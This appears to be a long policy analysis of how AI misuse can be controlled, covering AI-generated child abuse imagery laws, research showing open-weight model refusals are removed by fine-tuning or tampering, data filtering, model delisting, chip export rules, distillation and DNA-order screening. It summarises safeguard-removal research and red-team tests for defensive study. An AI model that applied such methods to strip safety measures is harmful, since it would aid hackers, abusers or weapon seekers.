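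The average also hides large differences between misusers. Suppose 10 per cent of amateurs avoid monitored services, providers catch 30 per cent of the rest, and a fifth of those caught move to an open model that serves them half as well. Monitoring then prevents 24 per cent of amateur misuse. If 70 per cent of professionals avoid monitored services, providers catch 20 per cent of the rest, and 90 per cent of those caught move to an open model that serves them 90 per cent as well, monitoring prevents about 1 per cent of professional misuse. If amateurs cause a fifth of the harm and professionals cause the rest, monitoring reduces total harm by about 6 per cent, even if nine in ten misusers are amateurs.

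The original example also leaves out people who return to the same provider or another closed model. Google's evidence of automatic registration and pooled accounts suggests that this is a serious omission. If 30 per cent of those caught came back this way and did as much harm as before, while half still moved to the open model, only 20 per cent would give up. The effect would fall by half:

0.6 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3) = 0.054, or 5.4 per cent

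In this example, blocked users who return through new accounts cancel nearly as much of the effect of blocking as those who switch to the open model. Providers can act against the new accounts, and they have another chance to catch the people using them.

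## AI-generated child abuse imagery: a misuse long served by open models

People who make child sexual abuse imagery have had capable open image models since 2022, whereas hackers had no open-weight model close to the best closed ones until 2026. For years, therefore, providers have been unable to see much of this misuse, and governments have had to look for controls that work without providers.

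Most of the evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and works to get it removed. AI-generated imagery causes harm even when no abuse was photographed. According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), much of it shows real children, including survivors of earlier abuse, and police lose time working out whether a child in a picture is real and needs rescuing.

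### Offenders who avoid hosted services

CARE's *Open source AI is being used by paedophiles* (2023) reported that Dan Sexton, IWF's chief technology officer, believed the imagery came from open-source software running on offenders' own computers. Three years later IWF still calls open models the "tool of choice". Its analysts have seen offenders on dark-web forums warn each other against hosted services, for fear that a company could trace them. Some forums ban members who use such services.

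Unlike the scammers and propagandists who kept using ChatGPT, the forum members think a lot about who might be watching, probably because possessing the images is itself a serious crime. Monitoring deters them from using hosted models but not from offending, so the offset for this group is probably close to one.

The finding covers only particular forums, and other offenders are less careful. The IWF also found abuse images on chatbot services on the open web. Thousands of sexual deepfakes of pupils and students circulated in South Korea in 2024, and more than 80 per cent of the people arrested were teenagers. Anthropic has sent NCMEC a growing number of reports, which suggests that some people still bring this material to a monitored service.

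The IWF says open image models trail commercial ones by several months, so monitoring might also delay offenders' access to better tools. But the IWF's count of realistic AI videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, so any delay for video is over.

### What a hosted service can still detect

A company that hosts an image model can check requests, uploaded pictures and results, and report the account's owner, but it can't monitor someone who runs the model on their own computer.

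Social networks may still find the images later by checking what users post, and police may find them by examining seized computers. But they lack the request and the payment record, and they see only what the offender has shared or kept. Hash-matching also works less well for AI imagery, because a new picture can't be matched until somebody has found it and added its fingerprint to the list.

### More offending or more detection?

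IWF's figures are rising, though less steadily than its headlines suggest. The table combines several of its publications.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI still images | about 7,000 | about 4,500 | 6,310 |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | not published with the images |
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | |
| Children's reports of faked images of themselves | | 397 | 420 |

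IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the total number of images and videos rose by 14 per cent in 2025. All of that growth was in video, as the number of still images fell by about a third. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF found more still images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The monthly rate was 2.8 times that of 2025 and about 1.8 times that of 2024, so the increase is large against either year but looks larger against 2025.

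Reports grew by 154 per cent in 2025, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), much faster than the number of images. A report can concern one picture or a large collection, so a single large collection can change the image count substantially without any change in the number of offenders. If the two counts cover the same material, the average report contained about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

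The way imagery is detected can push the figures up or down. IWF's analysts actively search for it, so their count depends partly on where they look. According to IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, they record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggests this. They will therefore miss more as the pictures become more realistic. New British regulations, described in Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*, require certain platforms to report abuse material to the National Crime Agency, so police figures may soon jump even if offending stays the same.

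The children's reports are useful because they do not depend on IWF's searches. They come from Report Remove, a UK service where young people can ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. The monthly rate of reports about faked images slightly more than doubled in 2026. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that the figures include images faked without AI. Part of the rise may also be due to more children having heard of the service.

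Offending probably increased in 2026, since the monthly rate more than doubled in two quite different counts. Nobody knows by how much, and neither count includes images that offenders never share. IWF also campaigns for AI regulation, which gives it a reason to stress the steepest figures, although it says that AI imagery is still a small part of what it handles. The 491 AI reports it confirmed in 2025 were less than 0.2 per cent of that year's total of 311,610.

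### A law against purpose-built generators

It was already a crime in the UK to make, possess or distribute child abuse imagery, including AI-generated imagery, but not to possess a model adapted to produce it. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years, and the next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The term covers programs, electronic files and online services made or adapted for creating abuse images.

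The definition depends on a model's purpose, so an offender cannot escape it by renaming or slightly altering the model, as they could with a list of banned models. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse, not at the developers of the general-purpose models they start from.

The offence has had no measurable effect yet. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. The official text of 25 August still marked the image-generator offence as not in force, and ministers have to set the date. News reports in October describing such models as already illegal may have been premature.

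Once it applies, police who seize a computer could charge its owner with possessing the model even if they find no images. The law could also apply to sellers, who make significant profits according to the factsheet. IWF found one anonymous web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims. But police would still need another way to find out whose computer to search, and the possession offence does not cover an offender who uses a general model that nobody has adapted.

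Suppliers can also operate from countries with weaker laws. The British offence applies to UK nationals acting abroad, but not to foreigners there. In March 2026, according to the IWF, no American federal law explicitly banned these generators, and the European Union was still negotiating a ban. One American court had ruled that the constitution might protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse imagery, though not its production.

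The Act also lets ministers authorise suitable organisations to hold image generators for testing. Under the older law, as IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* points out, a company that tested whether its model could produce abuse imagery risked committing a crime if the model did so. The change could matter most for open models, since testing them after release is too late.

### Removing models and cutting off payments

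A website that stores users' files is safe from prosecution under the new offence if it did not know a file was an image generator and removes it promptly on finding out. This gives websites a strong reason to respond to complaints but little reason to search for such files themselves.

Removing models mainly hinders casual offenders, since others can still get copies privately. Dark-web forums are unlikely to respond to complaints. The IWF counted 202 purpose-built models on one such forum in December 2025. Nobody has measured whether removals reduce the amount of imagery.

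Payment companies can put pressure on a website before any law applies to it. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, lost its card processor because it allowed explicit AI content. That month it also banned models that imitate real people. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 such models from Civitai on another large hosting site. Most of them depicted adult celebrities, so the case is only indirect evidence about child abuse imagery. Pressure from a payment company contributed to a change that years of criticism had not produced, but users undid part of it within two months.

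Pressure from payment companies works only on people who need to be paid through ordinary channels. IWF's analysts see that some sellers who advertise on the open web take cryptocurrency, while members of dark-web forums often share models and advice for free. Payment companies can make the trade less profitable and less visible to newcomers, but they have little influence over the most committed offenders.

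### Cleaning the training data

Developers can also remove abuse imagery from a model's training data. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed more than 1,000 abuse images among those linked in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train open image models. LAION, the organisation that compiled the dataset, withdrew it and in August 2024 published a cleaned version.

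Removing the links to abuse images from the dataset was worth doing for the victims' sake alone, since every new copy had pointed to pictures of their abuse. There is no evidence that it reduced the production of AI-generated abuse imagery. Models trained on the old data were already public, and offenders can use material they already have to adapt a clean model after its release. Developers of language models also filter their training data, and face the same problem that others can alter a model after its release.

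### Finding images when people share them

The factsheet cites a British law enforcement assessment that networking between offenders almost certainly underpins the vast majority of online child sexual abuse. People who generate images at home, where no provider can monitor them, often become detectable when they trade the images.

The best evidence that police can use this comes from Operation Cumberland, an international investigation of a group that distributed entirely AI-generated imagery. In February 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced 25 arrests and 273 identified suspects across 19 countries. The police did not need to monitor image generation, but they did need laws against the images themselves. Europol said the lack of such laws in some countries had made the work exceptionally difficult.

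Governments are putting more of the duty on platforms. *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), an announcement by DCMS, the British ministry for digital affairs and media, says platforms will have to remove users as soon as they share abuse material, and pornography sites will have to use detection technology. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) describes the rules as proposals from the regulator, Ofcom, with fines of up to 10 per cent of global revenue. The proposals date from November, so it is too early to look for results.

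The factsheet describes the border as a "unique chokepoint" for people who travel abroad to abuse children. Officers can scan a phone in about 15 seconds for images already in a police database. In trials, officers examined 44 travellers' devices with consent, and 70 per cent produced useful intelligence, about a third of it relevant to protecting children. The factsheet does not explain how officers chose the travellers, who may already have been under suspicion, so the rate is weak evidence about the general public.

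The scan finds only known images. It would flag someone who keeps older material or AI images that police have already catalogued, but not someone who carries only newly generated pictures. Platforms that rely on fingerprints have the same limitation. Software that classifies unfamiliar pictures can detect some of the new images, but it produces more false alarms.

Encrypted messaging leaves a larger gap because the messaging company cannot see the pictures. IWF's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* argues for checking pictures on the user's device before they are encrypted. This would restore detection at the point of sharing without reading messages in transit, but it would also inspect the pictures of every user, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

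### What carries over to other misuse

These controls work as well as they do because the image itself is illegal. Police who find one do not have to show what its owner meant to do with it, and a platform can block it without asking who posted it or why. Exploits, by contrast, have lawful uses, and an article by one of the Iranian operation's invented journalists could be legal and word for word the same as a real journalist's.

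Hackers and fraudsters also depend less on sharing what they make. A hacker can use an exploit against a company without showing it to anyone else, and a fraudster can send each victim a different message, so a list of known examples would catch little. Investigators have to look for the effects instead, such as an intrusion or a missing payment.

The controls on suppliers carry over better to fraud and hacking. Payment companies can refuse to serve the sellers of criminal chatbots, and police can infiltrate the forums where they advertise. A law against purpose-built tools could cover a chatbot sold openly for fraud, but for hacking tools the courts would have to decide whether a program was made for crime or for security testing. They don't face that question with a model adapted to produce child abuse imagery, because it has no lawful use outside authorised testing and police work.

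## What the makers and hosts of open models can still control

Most downloadable language models, including many with their safeguards removed, have lawful uses, unlike image generators adapted for child abuse. Control over language models therefore depends largely on the companies that supply them. The developer decides what a model learns before release. Websites then distribute the weights, and cloud companies rent out the hardware to run them.

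### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The developer then trains it to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the model's answers but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so a little more training can bring the harmful answers back. Developers have also tried "unlearning", which aims to suppress the knowledge itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse unlearning.

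In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusals survive tampering in 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried nine kinds of tampering and excluded results in which a model lost more than a tenth of its general ability, since a compliant but damaged model is of little use to a criminal. Every model lost its safeguards, including five with extra defences against tampering. After the most effective tampering, each model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 for harmless answers to 1 for fully compliant and convincing ones.

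The worst result matters more than the average here, because one stripped copy can serve everyone.

Inventors of new defences against tampering often report that their models withstand thousands of steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the weights. Hossain and colleagues note that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only a few hundred steps. A developer's own claim that its open model resists tampering therefore deserves some suspicion.

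### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can instead filter the pretraining data, so that the model never learns the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model saw all the data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining collection. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to put back documents that looked harmless. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

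The researchers tested the filtered models with questions about fairly harmless biology, as a proxy for knowledge of weapons. They had to discard many questions because a model could score 46 per cent on the original test just by picking the longest answer. On the harder of the two remaining tests, the filtered models did no better than chance, but their general knowledge did not suffer.

The team then tried to train the missing biology back into the filtered models. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles undid a competing safeguard but did not restore the missing biology in the filtered models.

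Ten thousand steps is not much, however, since the retraining took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect obtaining the training text to be the greater obstacle. Other researchers spent more than $200,000 producing the harmless biology text and questions used in such tests, and a dangerous collection would need rarer expertise. These requirements would stop most amateurs, but probably not a government.

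Filtered models can also use information that someone gives them, and they too did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard helped, but none of the defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find such text need the model less. This is only partly reassuring, because language models are especially good at explaining difficult papers to beginners.

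Later work supports the basic idea. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better as the models grew, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, about one 400th as many as GLM-5.3.

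OpenAI's results with gpt-oss-120b were less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. This is probably because the remaining half was enough to learn from, whereas the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* left almost nothing on the subject. Casper and colleagues also suspect that the details of the filter matter, but say that comparisons are difficult because developers rarely disclose how much they removed.

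Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. Knowledge of biological weapons comes from a fairly small number of specialised documents, while hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which developers want their models to have. A filter strict enough to keep GLM-5.3 from writing exploits would probably also have made it much less useful to programmers.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

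Before releasing a model, a developer can also test how harmful other people could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an adversary with technical skill, a seven-figure computing budget and access to specialised training material, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as this adversary, they trained one version of the model for biology and another for hacking.

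The team easily cut the refusal rate to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. The team then compared the two versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's best open model of the time. The hacking version barely improved on the original. None of the models, including o3, could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached the High level. OpenAI published the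 weights.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but the method is sound, because testing only the released version would have measured refusals that any serious adversary would remove. The comparison with other open models, if anything, overstated gpt-oss's relative danger, since the team did not give those models the same extra training. However, the team did not restore the biology documents it had filtered out of the training data, so a real adversary might have got further. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a warning from the machine learning professor David Krueger that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

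The finding on hacking was soon out of date for open models in general. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in July 2026, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, and all 32 in one of ten runs. The two simulations differ, but open models clearly improved at hacking in under a year.

### One listing removed, thousands left

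Most people who download an open model get it from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. This count is a poor measure of how many dangerous models there are, because it probably includes many small models and several versions of the same one, and a tag doesn't show what a model can do.

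Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another version by the same creator, also without safeguards but with a more neutral name, was still on the site in November. The creator says it refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. If the name made the difference, uploaders can avoid removal by choosing a more neutral one.

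Even that reading may overstate how consistent Hugging Face is. Stokel-Walker found another GLM-5.3 derivative, described as built for offensive cybersecurity, whose creators say it has produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left others.

Banning every model without safeguards would also affect lawful users. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Weidmann has an interest in the matter, but Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey who considers free distribution risky, agrees that these models help professionals investigate flaws. 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risk. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped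 explain how refusals work inside a model, wants a middle way that lets people customise models without removing every safeguard.

Nobody has measured whether delisting reduces hacking. As with image models, it probably hinders mainly casual misusers, because the original model stays available and a skilled attacker can remove its refusals.

Size may help a little with the largest models. Even in compressed form, GLM-5.3 takes up about 377 gigabytes, so a private website that supplied 1,000 people would have to send

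1,000 × 377 gigabytes = 377,000 gigabytes

Hugging Face pays for the traffic when people download models from its site. Without it, uploaders would need to pay for the traffic themselves or use a file-sharing network in which downloaders pass pieces of the files to one another. This would inconvenience uploaders but not stop them, and the inconvenience disappears for small models.

A hosting site could also keep a model listed and monitor who downloads it. Users must accept conditions before downloading the version of GLM-5.3 that stayed online, and a site that requires an account for this can record their downloads. Investigators might find such a list useful after an attack. But it would consist mostly of researchers and hobbyists, it would miss everyone who got the model elsewhere, and a criminal could open an account under a false name. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is a further complication,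 because Nvidia profits when more people run their own models.

### Renting the hardware

Someone with a copy of the weights still needs a computer that can hold them. The table assumes the same compression as before, half a byte per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 10 gigabytes | A good gaming computer |
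| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | One data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 gigabytes | Three data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each |

In practice GLM-5.3 needs more than three chips, because a model also uses memory for the text it is working on. Few individuals own such equipment, but many cloud companies rent it by the hour. At an illustrative price of $4 per chip per hour, a server with eight chips would cost

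8 × $4 × 24 = $768 a day

A criminal group could afford that, particularly for a short job such as writing an exploit. Tse and colleagues are right that the largest models favour well-resourced misusers, but running such a model, unlike retraining it, takes only modest resources.

How much a cloud company can see depends on what it sells. If it runs an open model as a service, it receives every request and can monitor and ban users much as OpenAI does. If it rents out a bare machine, it normally knows the customer's account, payment details and hours of use, but not what the customer asks the model. Looking inside rented machines would expose the confidential data of thousands of ordinary businesses, many of which rent machines to keep that data private.

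Hosts can still check who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Such a rule could help investigators trace an attack, but like an AI provider's identity checks, it would not show what a customer intended or stop intruders who use hacked accounts. Small foreign hosts might not apply it.

This control weakens as smaller models become more capable. In 2025 a single data-centre chip could run gpt-oss-120b, whose biology version performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues. Checks on cloud customers therefore work best against misuse that needs the newest and largest open models, and they work for only a limited time at each level of ability.

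### Slowing the next open model

Governments cannot recall GLM-5.3, but they may be able to delay its successors. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one, and few companies make the necessary chips. Restricting those chips would be closer to controlling the wholesale drug supply, which succeeded more often than controlling pharmacies.

American export rules restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. It is too early to see the rule's effect. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, which makes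 the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these rented chips.

A longer gap between releases would increase the capability lag, because an open model falls further behind until its successor arrives. If only one company published open models,

Average lag = lag on the day of release + half the time between releases

If open models lag by four months on release day and a new one comes out every six months, the average lag would be seven months. With a new one every year, it would be ten months, giving defenders three more months, or longer if the chip shortage also made each new model weaker. But several companies publish open models, so a delay at one matters less if another releases its own in the meantime.

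There are other reasons to expect less from export controls on chips. Smugglers have already got Nvidia chips past them, and Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted chips. If further training alone can produce gains in hacking ability like GLM-5.3's, chip limits will slow such gains less than they slow the development of entirely new models.

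The other limit concerns distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Distillation is common, but estimates of its importance differ. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that one US official considers it the main reason that Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

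Although providers can't monitor models that people have downloaded, they can monitor attempts to distil a closed model, because distillation requires sending it a great many requests. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. The company tries to protect individual answers and investigates coordinated campaigns. It pays particular attention to reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes while solving a problem, and regards protecting them as important for preventing cyberattacks. A trace can teach the copying model more than the answer alone because it includes the worked solution.

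Blocking harmful requests might also keep dangerous skills from being copied through distillation. The Decoder notes that Kimi K3 did well on general tests but scored only 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 76 per cent for the leading American models. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying Claude would have collected few examples of that skill. If this explains the gap, the safeguards made Kimi K3 less dangerous as well as blocking some customers' requests.

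The explanation is plausible but untested, and Moonshot may instead have put less effort into teaching its model to hack. Any protection was also brief, since within weeks GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent after training on finding flaws. Limits on distillation can remove a shortcut, but a developer can still teach its model the same skill another way.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial reason to stop distillation, because it helps cheaper competitors. That is a reason to ask for evidence that limits on distillation reduce misuse and not just competition, though it doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

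### What restrictions would cost

All these controls put the benefits of open models at risk. Tse and colleagues list several. Security teams can run an open model on their own machines and adapt it, without sending confidential data to a provider or depending on its rules. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and check a developer's claims. Smaller companies can build products without paying for a model of their own, and speakers of languages that the big companies neglect can adapt an open one. Z.AI helped write this list and has an obvious interest in it, but most of the benefits are hard to dispute.

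The claim that openness favours defenders is more doubtful. Zhang objects that an attacker needs only one way in while a defender must guard all of them, and that AI tools are still too unreliable for companies to trust with their most important systems. An early poll of experts suggested that attackers may have the advantage in the short term. Even so, defenders would not necessarily be safer without open models, because criminals would keep the copies they already have and small organisations would have to buy their defences from a few closed providers.

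The controls differ greatly in how much they burden these lawful users. Filtering weapons biology out of the training data does little harm to anyone except some biologists, who could give the model the missing papers themselves. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider of closed models could give a filtered model access to such papers only when it serves verified researchers. Chip limits are much less selective, because they slow an open model's progress in medicine and translation as much as in hacking.

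### Duties before release

A developer that publishes weights has to deal with the risks beforehand. Tse and colleagues therefore want closer scrutiny to start at a lower level of ability for open models than for closed ones. Following their framework is voluntary, and so is briefly withholding the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

Laws so far mainly require developers to be transparent about risks. California's SB 53 makes developers of the most advanced models disclose how they manage those risks, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation. The Act exempts many open models from some of the documentation requirements, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Reporting incidents is harder when the model is open, because its developer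 may never learn what people did with it.

Members of the US Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law. All three would set up government evaluations and let officials block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

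Prior approval suits open weights better than any rule that applies later, because a refusal cannot keep a model out of circulation after its release. But approval depends on tests that can miss dangers, and a wrong refusal would deprive defenders and researchers of a useful model. Jurisdiction is a larger problem. Congress can regulate American developers and websites, but the most capable open models for hacking in 2026 came from China, and their developers could publish the weights on a site outside the United States.

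## Screening DNA orders: a control that does not depend on which model was used

A government that cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model can still regulate what people buy in its own country. This matters most for biological weapons, because someone who wants to produce a dangerous virus needs materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill as well as advice. One of the materials is usually synthetic DNA. Christine Wormuth of NTI, a non-profit security organisation, describes buying it as the point where "digital ideas become physical reality". Companies make the DNA to order from a sequence that the customer sends them.

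A supplier that checks an order sees the same sequence whether the buyer got advice from a closed model, a downloaded model that doesn't refuse requests, or a textbook. Filtering biology out of training data, by contrast, affects only the models whose developers filter their data.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, compares synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where a control could go, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and finds none as promising. Many of the other inputs matter for only a few pathogens, so an attacker could avoid the control by choosing a different pathogen, and a pipette order gives no indication of what the buyer intends. Sentinel Bio funds work on DNA screening and so has a stake in this conclusion, but the reasoning is persuasive. Only about 200 companies worldwide sell DNA long enough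 to form whole genes, so the market has relatively few sellers, more like the wholesale chemical trade than like pharmacies.

### How a supplier checks an order

Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and agreed on a voluntary code. The code covers checks on customers and sequences, record-keeping, and guidelines for alerting the authorities to suspicious orders, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

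The supplier first checks the customer's identity and whether they have a plausible reason to buy, for example by looking at their employer, their publications and sanctions lists. Software then compares the order with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, a staff member reviews the order and may ask the customer about it. Some matches are harmless, and the American framework of 2024 let suppliers exempt listed sequences that pose no known risk (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). After these checks, the supplier ships, refuses or reports the order.

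A DNA supplier can tell legitimate customers from malicious ones more easily than an AI company can tell a security tester from a criminal hacker. Vaccine researchers order parts of dangerous viruses, but few other people have a reason to, and most of those researchers work for an institution that can vouch for them.

Comparing sequences is cheap, and free software can do it, but checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human review cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check, which was at least as accurate, cost $1.18. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders only once, the human review adds 7 to 20 per cent to the price and the AI-assisted check adds less than 2 per cent.

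### Few suppliers have a legal duty to screen

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy is a condition of funding, not a general law. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To qualify, suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, using systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

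An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy DNA from any supplier. A future president could also revise the policy without congressional approval. Two bills pending in Congress could cover the rest of the market.

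In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would write DNA-order screening into binding law, noting that national rules were "divergent or absent". The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both adopt the act (European Parliament, *European Biotech Act*). Health ministers held only their first debate on it in June 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*).

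| | Binding law for all suppliers | What applies in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None; two bills pending | Funding condition, in full force from October 2027 |
| European Union | None; Biotech Act proposed | National rules, where they exist, and voluntary screening |
| United Kingdom | None; a government priority since 2025 | Voluntary screening |

Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. In an open letter published by GEN in June 2026, scientists and technology executives, including the Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's Sam Altman, asked American lawmakers to require it. Altman has a commercial interest in rules that apply to DNA suppliers instead of AI companies, but some of the largest American DNA suppliers have also endorsed legislation. They already pay for screening and want their competitors to do the same.

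IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 in avoided harm for every £1 spent, or a net £150 million a year. Any such estimate depends heavily on how likely a deliberate pandemic is, which nobody knows.

### How much of the market screens

Nobody publishes a reliable figure for how widely DNA orders are screened. Diggans (2025), in *Protecting DNA Data Storage Biosecurity for an Abiological Application*, gives the IGSC's membership as 40 companies from ten countries. There are roughly 200 suppliers worldwide, which suggests that about a fifth have committed to the voluntary code. The share of orders they handle is probably much larger, because the biggest companies tend to screen, and some companies outside the IGSC screen as well. But for a buyer looking for a careless supplier, the number of such companies matters more than their sales.

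Joining a voluntary scheme also doesn't guarantee good screening. IFP describes a 2025 study suggesting that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks, though critics disputed its method. IFP says that three unpublished studies, including one its authors worked on, support the general finding, and that some companies that claimed to screen did so poorly. Outsiders can't check the unpublished studies, but researchers probably couldn't publish the details without helping attackers.

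The American policy responds to this weakness. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers declared that they screened orders, whereas NIST will now test both the screening systems and the suppliers. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on *Science*'s coverage, Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly.

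IFP's authors want 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030. A simple calculation shows why they think partial coverage achieves little at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppliers who screen catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders, and that an attacker picks suppliers at random. The chance that one order gets through is

1 − (share of suppliers that screen × 0.9)

| Suppliers that screen | Attacker succeeds with one order | Attacker succeeds within three orders |
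|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 99% |
| 50% | 55% | 91% |
| 80% | 28% | 63% |
| 100% | 10% | 27% |

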